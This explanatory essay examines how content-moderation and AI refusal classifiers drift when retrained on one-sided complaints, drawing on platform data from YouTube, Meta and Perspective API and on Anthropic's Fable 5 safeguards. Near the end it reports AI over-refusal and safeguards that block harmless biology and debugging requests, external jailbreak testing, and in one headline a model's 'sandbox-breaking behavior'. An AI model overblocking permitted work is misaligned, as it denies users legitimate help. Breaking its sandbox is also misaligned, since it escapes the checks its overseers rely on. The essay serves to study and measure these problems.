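In the earlier retraining example, three monthly batches of reports, 45 threats in all, raised the score of angry posts that mentioned a weapon to 0.52. The classifier then blocked all such posts, so there were no more missed threats to report. If the company keeps the 45 reports in the training data forever and adds nothing else about such posts, the block is permanent, even without new reports.

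Suppose instead that the company deletes reports after six months. The first batch drops out of the training set, the score falls to 0.46 and the classifier allows the posts again. People report new threats, and three months later the classifier blocks the posts again. It would allow these posts for three months, block them for four and repeat the cycle, much like the alternating model that Perdomo and colleagues describe.

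Expiry therefore prevents the permanent block but does not put the boundary in the right place, so the company would still need a random audit sample. Some systems have expiry built in, such as the models in Dasari's simulations, which retrain on a buffer of recent data.

### Blocks that produce their own evidence

Reports of missed harms limit themselves, because blocking a kind of post ends the reports about it. Other kinds of records grow with each decision based on them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses software that sends police to the areas where past records show the most crime. Officers discover crimes only where they go, and those discoveries are added to the records that the software uses next.

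They modelled this as an urn containing balls of two colours, one for each area. Each day a ball is drawn at random and the officer goes to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. If one area has a crime rate of 10% and the other 11%, the officer eventually spends almost all their time in the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split is random, and the balls in the urn at the start determine which splits are likely.

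One simulation used crime estimates for two districts of Oakland, California. An even-handed policy would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the district with more estimated crime, but the simulation moved towards sending 100% there. Randomly deleting old records made little difference, because the new ones had the same bias.

Crime reports from residents, which did not depend on where the police were, reduced the error but did not remove it. If these reports count as much as police discoveries, the formula of Ensign and colleagues gives the busier district a share of about 60%. The independent reports stopped the runaway feedback, but the share still settled at a biased value. A few complaints about wrong blocks have a similar effect in the threshold example.

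A harm classifier would resemble the policing software if the company's reviewers mainly checked posts that the classifier already rated as likely harmful. The reviewers would add the harm they found to the training data, while similar harm in other posts went unrecorded. Ensign and colleagues corrected their model by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visited the area. If 90% of visits go to one area, the model drops 90% of the crimes discovered there. A company could similarly give less weight to labels from the kinds of post it reviews most.

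The feedback loop is even stronger if the company stores each blocked post as an example of harm. In the first month after it began blocking angry posts, the company would add 100 posts labelled harmful, and the score for angry posts would rise from 0.52 to 0.71. A month later the score would reach 0.80. Deleting the 45 reports that started the expansion would then lower the score only to 0.77, so it would no longer undo the expansion.

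Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, worked out when this kind of amplification has a limit. In each round, the training set gains m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model. If a newly trained model is never more than δ more biased than its own training data, the total amplification stays below

δ(m + k)/m,

however many rounds follow. With 1,000 human labels, 4,000 model labels and a δ of 2 percentage points, the limit is 10 percentage points. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

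A small δ is hard to achieve when a model always picks the more likely label. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of pictures of women who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses. The most accurate classifier labels them all as nurses, which makes the next training set more lopsided. A model that labelled a random two thirds as nurses would keep the proportion steady. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, gender bias grew in an image-labelling system and toxicity grew in a language model, but a skewed set of ordinary pictures stayed stable.

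A harm classifier with a threshold makes the same kind of all-or-nothing choice, so human labels are an important safeguard, but only if they are independent of the classifier. If new reviewers learn the policy by studying posts that the classifier removed, their labels may repeat its mistakes, in which case the real m is smaller than the company thinks. How often this happens is an open question. Independence matters more than the other conditions because reviewers trained this way would repeat the error even in a random audit.

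Missing labels can also do damage when none of the recorded labels are false. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the theory of stable models to lenders and others who learn outcomes only for the people they accept. In its simplest example, every applicant would repay, but the lender accepts only the 10% who have a certain feature. With full information, the best available model would give that feature no weight, but a model retrained only on accepted applicants gives it the largest weight allowed, and so rates the rejected applicants as low as it can. This happens in a single round, without any applicant changing their behaviour.

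The proposed remedy is to set upper and lower limits on how likely the rejected applicants are to repay, and to train for the worst case within those limits. The possible error grows with the share of people rejected and the uncertainty about whether they would repay. In lending simulations, the results came close to those of retraining with every label. For a harm classifier, an audit of blocked items could supply the limits.

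### Testing with a frozen set

A company can measure whether a real classifier it owns has drifted, rested or ratcheted. To do so, it collects several hundred borderline items of many kinds, has reviewers label them under the written policy, and keeps them out of all training. It then runs every new version on the same items, at the threshold that version uses in live traffic.

Comparing the number of harmless items that the new version starts to block with the number it stops blocking can reveal drift. Without drift, the two should be roughly equal. If the decision changes for 24 harmless items, chance alone would make 20 or more of them newly blocked about once in 1,300 tests. This calculation treats the items as independent, but the decisions on near-copies would change together, so the set needs variety. Also scoring the items with the new model at the old threshold shows whether the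 model or the threshold caused the change.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) ran a test of this kind on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. They rescored about 100,000 prompts whose published scores dated from 2020 or earlier. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic, so the category had narrowed. They recommend that benchmarks rescore a control set whenever they add a model.

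The way the prompts were selected probably exaggerates the fall. The dataset has equal numbers of sentences from four ranges of the old scores, and high scores are rare in ordinary text. Its top range would therefore contain many sentences that the old version had overrated, and almost any new version would score them lower. A company can avoid this by having reviewers decide which items are borderline instead of relying on the classifier's scores.

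Outsiders can run similar tests on AI assistants. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) fixed a set of 141 biology prompts before testing any model and ran each prompt five times because answers vary. The prompts come in groups of three that ask for the same task with a harmless, borderline or dangerous target. Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% worse than earlier versions at separating the harmless prompts from the dangerous ones, and no better at detecting the dangerous ones. The test covers everything between the user and the answer, so it cannot show whether the change came from a refusal classifier or the assistant's own training.

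A frozen set can also stop a bad version before release. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), which concerns document sorting, proposes this check because retraining can make one category worse while average accuracy improves. Safety classifiers also face this risk. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), training on 480 examples collected after the traffic had shifted raised a classifier's recall by about 6 percentage points, but in four of five runs the classifier then exceeded the pre-shift limit on overblocking. After a new audit of 300 labels and an adjustment to a small add-on classifier, all five runs met the earlier standard.

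Gates need separate limits for missed harm and overblocking, because developers may prefer updates that prioritise catching harm. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for updating toxicity classifiers, favours training on high-risk and uncertain examples over a balanced random sample, and its main goal is to detect toxic content. A gate that measured only detection would not catch steady overblocking.

To test whether the expansion persists after the training data stops being one-sided, the company has to keep scoring the frozen set. It could make wrong blocks easier to report, or add a random audit sample to training, and then check whether the harmless items that earlier versions had started to block are allowed again. If the items stay blocked, the company can train one trial version without the old reports and another without labels derived from past blocks, and see which one allows the items.

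The frozen set cannot show whether blocking has changed what people post. To test this, Gower-Winter and colleagues propose a separate experiment in which the system assigns decisions to groups of items in a fixed pattern, regardless of what the model predicts, and swaps the decisions at intervals. If a kind of item becomes more or less common depending on which decision it receives, the decisions are probably the cause. In their simulations, the method raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs. It also requires a platform to allow some items that it believes are harmful, so a platform could try it on mild insults or suspected spam, but not on the most dangerous material.

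## Have the classifiers of online platforms expanded in one direction?

The public record does not show a steady expansion. Large platforms widened their written rules on hate speech for more than a decade, then loosened some of them. YouTube removed far more videos in spring 2020, then fewer that summer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has deliberately removed less since January 2025. Platforms don't normally publish how successive versions of a classifier score the same items, so the evidence is mostly policies, removal counts and the companies' own estimates of their mistakes.

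### Written rules on hate speech

The longest documented expansion is in written policy. In *Scope Creep*, Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou (2023) traced the hate speech rules of eight platforms from each platform's founding to 2023. The average number of protected characteristics, such as race or disability, rose from below five before 2011 to eight by 2017 and twelve by 2020. The rules also came to name more kinds of speech.

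| Explicitly banned | Platforms in 2014 | In 2018 | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech or hateful content | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Threats or incitement against protected groups | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Dehumanising language | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Slurs | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful stereotypes | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Conspiracy theories about protected groups | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every platform except Reddit had expanded its policy since first adopting one, though not always steadily. YouTube banned slurs and stereotypes in 2006, dropped both from its definition in 2008, and restored them in 2019 along with several new categories.

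Counting explicit categories probably overstates the change. A platform that banned "hateful content" in 2014 could already remove a dehumanising post, so naming dehumanisation as a category later may only have spelled out what moderators were already doing. But much of the expansion was real, because most of the eight platforms had no explicit ban on hate speech in 2014.

Some of the expansion has since reversed. The campaign group Free Press found that the largest companies rolled back policies against hate, harassment and lies during 2023, according to MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads* (2023). Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) that platforms have loosened content rules and cut moderation staff since 2024. The rules have moved in both directions, though they have not returned to where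 they were in 2014.

Mchangama and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the expansion. They mention advertiser pressure and laws such as Germany's NetzDG of 2017, which required platforms to remove clearly illegal posts. NetzDG can't be the whole explanation, because platforms expanded their rules both before and after it. Another possible cause is what the law professor Eugene Volokh calls "censorship envy", in which protection for one group leads others to ask for the same. These requests are also a form of one-sided complaint, but they influence the people who write the policy, so they could expand the rules without a classifier.

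### YouTube during the pandemic

When a platform widens its policy, its classifier eventually comes to reflect the new rules, because reviewers apply them when labeling new examples. YouTube widened its hate speech policy in 2019, and its removals for hate speech then rose even though its total removals fell. Mchangama and colleagues collected these data from YouTube's transparency reports.

| Quarter | All videos removed | Removed as hate speech |
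|---|---|---|
| October–December 2018 | 8.8 million | 19,000 |
| October–December 2019 | 5.9 million | 89,000 |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 80,000 |
| July–September 2020 | 7.9 million | about 87,000 |

The surge in the spring of 2020 had a different cause. The pandemic had sent many of YouTube's reviewers home. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), the company chose to let its software remove more videos without review, accepting that some would be harmless, rather than limit automated enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

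Hate speech removals hardly changed in the same months, so the widening was mostly confined to areas that managers had picked. The written policy on hate speech did not change noticeably in scope either. YouTube had in effect lowered the threshold for removal without review, since videos that would once have waited for a human reviewer now came down immediately. It also softened the penalty for unreviewed removals by no longer issuing strikes, the warnings that can cost a creator their channel, unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules.

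The appeal figures suggest that precision fell, as YouTube had expected. Appeals rose from 165,941 in the first quarter to 325,439 in the second, according to MyJoyOnline. Removals rose almost as fast, from 6.1 million in the first quarter according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, so uploaders appealed just under 3% of removals in both quarters. But the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, so YouTube reinstated about 7 of every 1,000 removed videos in the first quarter and about 14 in the second. These rates are approximate because some uploaders appeal in the quarter after the removal.

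In August 2020 YouTube said that it was sending reviewers to the areas of highest impact as they returned to work. Removals did not keep rising once the pressure eased. They fell to 7.9 million that quarter, which undid about two thirds of the increase since the start of the year. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) reports that YouTube had removed more videos than that, 9.0 million, in the spring of 2019.

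The counts cannot show whether the learned boundary also returned to its earlier position. YouTube says it needs human review to train its systems, and that each quarter reviewers clear millions of videos that the software flagged wrongly. With fewer reviewers, it would have had fewer of these harmless examples to train on. Later versions could also have learned to repeat the software's mistakes if YouTube had stored unreviewed removals as examples of harm, but there is no public evidence that it did.

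### Meta since January 2025

Meta began scaling back its filters in January 2025, when Zuckerberg announced that they would concentrate on illegal and severe violations and that the company would require higher confidence before removing content. Meta would act on milder violations only after somebody reported them. Zuckerberg called this a tradeoff and said that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

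The company then raised thresholds. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how it also audited its automated systems, switched off those that made too many mistakes, and gave other classifiers additional signals. According to the same report, Meta was removing millions of items a day in December 2024 and estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a total reduction there of more than 75%.

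Precision has improved less. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives figures above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram for that quarter. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% and 92% for mid-2026.

The two kinds of figure are consistent if Meta cut its mistakes largely by removing less. Suppose a company removes 1,000 posts a day and 150 of the removals are wrong. To cut its mistakes by 75%, to about 37, while 10% of its removals are still wrong, it has to remove only about 370 posts a day. This calculation is only a rough guide to Meta, because its 75% figure covers the United States and its precision figures are global. In its coverage of the 2025 figures, Social Media Today similarly argued that Meta was letting through material it could have caught and presenting this as progress.

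Even at the new level, the absolute number of mistakes is large. Meta says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted in the third quarter of 2025, but 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. A bug also interrupted the improvement in the last quarter of 2025, more than doubling false positives for a very brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Someone who compared only the versions before and during the bug could easily have mistaken the increase for a trend.

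The contraction doesn't cover everything. In the first half of 2026, Meta used large language models to find nudity on Facebook that its older systems had missed. The contraction never included child safety, because the filters were still meant to detect illegal and severe material.

In 2025, Facebook and Instagram users complained that Meta had wrongly banned their accounts for child safety violations. Meta's precision figures count pieces of content, so they don't measure how common such bans were. A wrongful ban harms a person far more than losing a post, especially when the ban implies a serious crime.

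Some review of bans has followed, though not aimed at these cases in particular. In December 2025 Meta said that it would keep checking banned accounts, partly to make sure that no ban still rested on a policy that no longer existed. Such a ban is itself a small ratchet, because it outlasts its rule. But the check does little for someone wrongly accused under a rule that is still in force. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has also taken up for the first time how Meta disables accounts. Until there are figures for wrongful bans before and after a correction, nobody outside the company can tell whether the child-safety systems widened or have since narrowed.

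### Samples that do not wait for complaints

Meta's figures come from two kinds of sample. To estimate precision, reviewers relabel a sample of removed items under the policy. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may check an item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta uses the other sample to estimate prevalence, the share of content views that go to material breaking the rules. This sample covers content the classifier did not remove, weighted by how many people saw it.

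Suppose that 0.10% of views on a platform are of violating posts, and that a news story makes users twice as likely to report them. Reports would double, and a company relying only on reports would conclude that its classifier was missing twice as much. Reviewers who labelled 100,000 randomly chosen views would still find about 100 violations, give or take 20. With a sample of that size, they would probably also detect a real rise to 0.15%.

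Samples of removed items are just as useful for estimating false positives. Counting only successful appeals as errors would put YouTube's precision at 98.6% in the spring of 2020, even though the company had openly accepted lower accuracy that quarter. A company that samples both removed items and items left up can estimate its false positives and missed harms even if nobody complains about either.

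An overall figure can still hide a badly calibrated classifier. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook in a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces for violence and incitement. If a platform removed 300 million pieces of spam with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 50% precision, its overall precision would be about 94%. Meta avoids this problem internally by measuring each category separately before adding up its mistakes, but the global percentages it highlights do not show the differences between categories.

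Estimates from sampling also depend on how reviewers label content, and Meta's labelling has changed. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. It gave the same explanation for most of the previous quarter's increases, which included a rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook.

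This is the best evidence in the platform record that labels can shift while the written policy stays the same. The new labels may be more accurate, with better-trained reviewers catching violations they used to overlook, or they may reflect a stricter reading of borderline posts. Relabelling old posts would measure the shift, and comparing the changed labels with the policy would help show which explanation is right. Either way, the change came from management, not from users' reports.

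Prevalence also changes for other reasons. Violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, after Meta adjusted its detection technology. It rose to 0.20–0.21% by the middle of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events. A company that retrained its classifier after every increase would sometimes be reacting to a war and sometimes to the effects of its own reviewer training.

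In March 2026 Meta said that it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence. This should make larger samples affordable. But if the measuring models make the same errors as the models that remove posts, and both start to classify more harmless posts as harmful, the measurements would make the removals look accurate.

Measurement alone does not correct a classifier. A company can publish excellent prevalence figures and still retrain its classifier on reported misses. Meta's audits in 2025 mattered because the company switched systems off in response.

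### A classifier that narrowed

Perspective API, the toxicity classifier built by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, offers the closest thing to a direct test because outsiders could send it the same text at different times. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored old prompts and found that the toxic category had narrowed sharply, though the way the prompts had been selected probably exaggerated the change.

This objection mostly does not apply to other texts in the study. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored passages that language models had written for HELM, a public benchmark, and nobody had picked those passages for their high scores. Results changed for 13 of the 37 models. A few rose slightly, but the largest changes were decreases. For one OpenAI model, the share of passages rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. In a separate experiment that other researchers had published only months earlier, the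 average of the worst scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Selection therefore cannot explain the whole decline.

The older version of the classifier had evidently relied on incidental features, such as foreign names and technical terms, and later versions relied on them less. The toxicity score of a plain sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for the opening of a sentence defining arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for a sentence about an Indian technology company fell from 0.77 to 0.01. Few prompts changed from harmless to toxic, and the biggest increases among them were for swear words in unusual spellings or compounds. Overall, the later versions classified fewer prompts as toxic and separated toxic prompts from harmless ones better.

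A site that hid comments scoring above 0.5 would have started showing some comments it would previously have hidden, without changing its settings. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes, so the site's owners couldn't have looked up the reason.

This opacity also makes the cause hard to establish. Perspective's best-known failures were false positives, such as high scores for harmless statements about being gay. Jigsaw itself reported this problem publicly and later ran a public competition to reduce it. The most prominent reports concerned overblocking, and the boundary narrowed, as the complaint model would predict. But a better model design or more varied training data could have produced the same result, and no public record connects particular complaints to particular updates.

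An average decline may also not extend to every group. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages and disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs. The classifier may have become more lenient towards football clubs without improving much for these speakers.

Perspective API will be available only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and further tests will be impossible after that. Hartmann and colleagues have stored its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to compare other classifiers with those scores, but they won't be able to reconstruct its intermediate versions.

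### How much of this came from complaints?

Very little of the documented change can be traced to retraining on complaints. YouTube's surge in removals followed a staffing crisis and a decision to err on the side of removal. Meta narrowed its enforcement after a decision by its chief executive, when accusations of censorship had become a political issue. Law, advertisers and campaigners are more plausible causes of the broader hate speech policies than any training set.

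YouTube's figures allow a rough check of whether complaints determine its removal threshold. In the spring of 2020, its software first detected 95% of the videos it removed, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). At most about 570,000 removals therefore began with a person, compared with about 163,000 successful appeals, a ratio of up to 3.5 to one. If YouTube had adjusted its threshold by an equal step for each valid complaint, the reports of missed harms would have led it to remove even more videos. Instead, removals fell by 31% in the next quarter. Fewer harmful uploads could account for part of the fall, so the check isn't conclusive, but it suggests that complaints did not determine the threshold.

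Appeals were also a minor source of harmless examples. YouTube reinstated about 41,000 videos on appeal in the first quarter of 2020, while its reviewers normally clear millions of wrongly flagged videos in a quarter. Training data drawn from those reviews would include far more of the classifier's mistakes than uploaders reported. The reviewed videos are still a biased sample, because reviewers look mainly at what the software flags, but this bias exposes false positives.

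An episode at Facebook fits the suspected mechanism better. Facebook's hate speech removals fell from 13.5 million to 10.6 million in the third quarter of 2022, and Meta credited more accurate AI that could recognise, for instance, friends insulting each other affectionately. Mchangama and colleagues infer that Facebook may have been removing such banter for years. If so, many false positives had persisted even though users could appeal. This would be expected if few people bother to appeal over a joke, but also if the classifier had never been able to recognise jokes, and the figures do not show that the problem had been growing. Better technology then narrowed the range of posts removed without any change of policy.

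Meta's newer approach may give complaints more influence. The company now waits for a report before acting on milder violations, so the posts its reviewers see in these categories will increasingly be ones that somebody objected to. If Meta trains future classifiers mainly on those labels, the one-sided sample could widen the classifiers' boundaries even when every label is correct. Meta could supply the missing harmless posts by also training on the random samples it uses for its quarterly figures.

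## Have the refusal classifiers of AI assistants expanded in one direction?

Anthropic's refusal classifiers, the best documented, have moved in both directions. They blocked fewer harmless requests between early 2025 and early 2026, then far more when the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and fewer again after updates in August, September and November. There is less evidence on OpenAI's systems, but it is also mixed. Most of the figures come from the companies, and they cover wrongly blocked requests better than missed harms.

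### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic introduced the design behind its current classifiers in a 2025 paper on Constitutional Classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of request to block and to allow. A language model generates many examples of both kinds, and engineers train the classifier on them. Because the constitution describes harmless requests, the training data includes them even if no user has complained about a refusal. This protects against the one-sided sample that reports of missed harms produce, as long as the generated examples resemble real requests.

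These early classifiers mainly guarded against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A prototype resisted attack well but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The improved version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the assistant's refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that was not statistically significant. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that a successor refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

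Overblocking fell during this period, even though Anthropic was paying outsiders throughout to find harmful requests that the classifiers missed. Many reported misses therefore don't always make a classifier stricter. Overblocking probably fell because the company was also measuring refusals on ordinary traffic and trying to reduce them.

### The launch of Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 reversed this trend. In its launch post, Anthropic called the model's safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

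That is a smaller jump from 0.05% than it seems, because a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.26% chance of triggering a classifier, about 5% of sessions would be affected. But blocks probably cluster, since someone who asks one question about viruses is likely to ask another.

Most of the increase came from a decision to cover more subjects. Earlier models had blocked a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons. Fable 5 sent most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic said it did this because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, the underlying model predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and it beat specialised software even though it had not been trained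 to do that software's job.

The company chose to release the model early with safeguards it knew were too broad, instead of waiting for a more precise classifier. It promised to narrow the safeguards later.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic published the rules that the classifier is meant to follow. They divide requests into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
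| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block for general users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, security training | Allow |

The safety margin, the zone of probably harmless requests that the company knowingly blocks, mostly overlaps with the low-risk tier. It also reaches into the benign tier, where Anthropic says any blocks are likely to be false positives. A classifier that blocks a harmless request in the margin is therefore working as its developers intended, and a complaint about that block concerns a false positive the company had already accepted.

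Complaints came at once. Silicon Canals reported that a model marketed for scientific research could not explain what a prion is without switching to a weaker one. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". The day after the launch, Anthropic confirmed it was working to reduce false positives in biology.

### One report and a stricter classifier

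On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argued that one narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It also mentioned many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad. Three days of those complaints had by then brought a promise to improve, while a single report of missed harm had led to the model being taken off the market.

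The model returned on 1 July with the stricter classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. Anthropic's rules put debugging in the benign tier, so under those rules the classifier's extra flags on debugging were mistakes.

The update is still a poor example of gradual drift from retraining, because engineers built the classifier to stop one specific behaviour and accepted the extra flags in advance. They also did this under a government order, which ordinary error reports don't come with.

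Anthropic then made it easier to report missed harms. In announcing the model's return, Anthropic said it had opened a programme for security researchers to submit bypasses and was setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For wrongly blocked requests, it announced no equivalent and promised only to keep refining the classifier. These changes should raise the report rate for missed harms (*a*) and leave the rate for false positives (*b*) roughly unchanged.

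Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have proposed a draft scale for rating bypasses that works partly against this lean. Assessors first judge how far a bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If it takes them no further, the assessors classify it as informational and stop. The Amazon report would probably have scored zero or close to it, since Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same work. A company that followed the scale would have less reason to retrain a classifier over a finding like that.

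However, assessors using the scale may raise the final rating above the calculated score if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it. This rule is understandable in a system for emergencies, but it would bias the classifier towards blocking more if the ratings are also used to choose which bypasses lead to retraining.

### Three rounds of loosening

Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards on 7 August, its cybersecurity safeguards on 1 September with the release of Fable 5.1, and both on 9 November with Fable 5.2. It reported a reduction each time.

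| Date | Subject | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Biology | About 85% fewer switches to a weaker model |
| 1 September | Cybersecurity | About 60% fewer false positives in Claude Code |
| 9 November | Cybersecurity | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |
| 9 November | Biology | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The September figure appears in MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026), and the November figures appear in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

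If the biology figures could be multiplied, 100 switches in June would have become 15 in August and 9 in November. For cybersecurity, 100 would have become 40 and then 16. The cybersecurity calculation is especially rough, because the September figure counts false positives in one product and the November figure counts all blocks in three products.

The reductions came partly from new rules and partly from new classifiers. For the August biology update, Anthropic first rewrote the rules, consulting experts inside and outside the company. After the update, Fable 5 still switched models for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists gained much less than students and patients.

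The September update also changed what the classifier is meant to block. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model may now search for vulnerabilities in source code. The classifier still blocks searches in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Allowing requests that the old classifier blocked on purpose lowers the number of blocks, even if the classifier has become no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

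The results on defensive coding are better evidence that the classifier itself improved. Debugging and secure coding were already in the benign tier in July, so a change of definition cannot explain why fewer of those conversations were blocked. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations with two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how often different classifiers would block them. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, but more than the classifiers for two other recent models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

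This comes close to the test with a frozen set of items, because each version classified the same conversations. It also avoids a bias in a simple count of blocks. Programmers who gave up on Fable 5 over the summer would have stopped generating blocks but could still appear in a sample of traffic from older models. The weak point is the language model that chose the sample. If it makes the same mistakes as the classifier, it would have left out harmless conversations that both misclassify as offensive.

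It is unclear whether the boundary returned to where it was before the July tightening. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 "at launch". If that means 9 June, the September update more than reversed the July one. If it means the relaunch on 1 July, the comparison starts from the stricter classifier, and the boundary may have returned only part of the way. November's further reduction makes a full return likely for ordinary coding, but nobody has published scores for the same requests before July, after July and in November.

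Restrictions on biology are still broader than they were before June. Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks, whereas the models before Fable 5 blocked only a narrow selection related to weapons. Fable 5.2 is also much more capable than those models, so the broader restrictions may be justified. The system card for Fable 5.1 gives the same reason for a "wider safety margin" in cybersecurity, where the new model was more capable. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, a company can have a reason to widen the margin every time, even without any reports of missed harms.

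### Fewer blocks, but how many more misses?

A classifier that blocks less may have become more accurate, or only more permissive. For the August biology update, Anthropic said it had checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 switches in June concerned requests that Anthropic still wanted to block in August, and that the total fell from 100 to 15. If the new classifier still caught all 10, wrong switches fell from 90 to 5. If it caught only 5, wrong switches fell from 90 to 10, and the classifier now misses half of the requests it should block. The company could truthfully announce an 85% reduction in switches in either case.

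More is known about cybersecurity, where Anthropic published the share of harmful examples that each classifier flagged in an internal test. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, meaning that they cannot score any higher. This result rules out a collapse in detection, but not a small increase in misses on harder cases.

Tests with active attackers are more demanding. In one, a language model without safeguards plays a hacker and gets 400 attempts to make the protected model complete a task. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Three outside organisations also tried to get past the safeguards:

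- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests, but got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

Together, these results suggest that Anthropic reduced false positives in cybersecurity mainly by improving the classifier and changing the rules on source code, without letting through much more of what it still wants to block. But Anthropic selected and published the results, and the testers were working for the company. Anthropic says only that the safeguards for Fable 5.2 are as robust as before.

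The training data for the cybersecurity classifier still lean towards missed harms. Anthropic started with harmful conversations, altered them to resemble the bypasses it worried about most, and repeatedly added new attacks generated by automated systems. A company that does this can produce thousands of misses itself and no longer depends on anyone to report them. The classifier became less prone to overblocking anyway, presumably because Anthropic also trained it on harmless requests and checked new versions against them. So training on many examples of missed harms need not make a classifier block more if the company puts comparable effort into finding false positives.

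### Refusals by the assistants themselves

An assistant can also decline a request without a classifier intervening. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports how often five models did this with the separate classifiers switched off, on prompts covering 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. On Anthropic's website, claude.ai, the models also receive a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions.

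| Model | Harmless prompts refused, no system prompt | Harmless prompts refused, claude.ai | Harmful prompts handled safely, no system prompt | Harmful prompts handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.03% | not available there | 97.09% | not available there |

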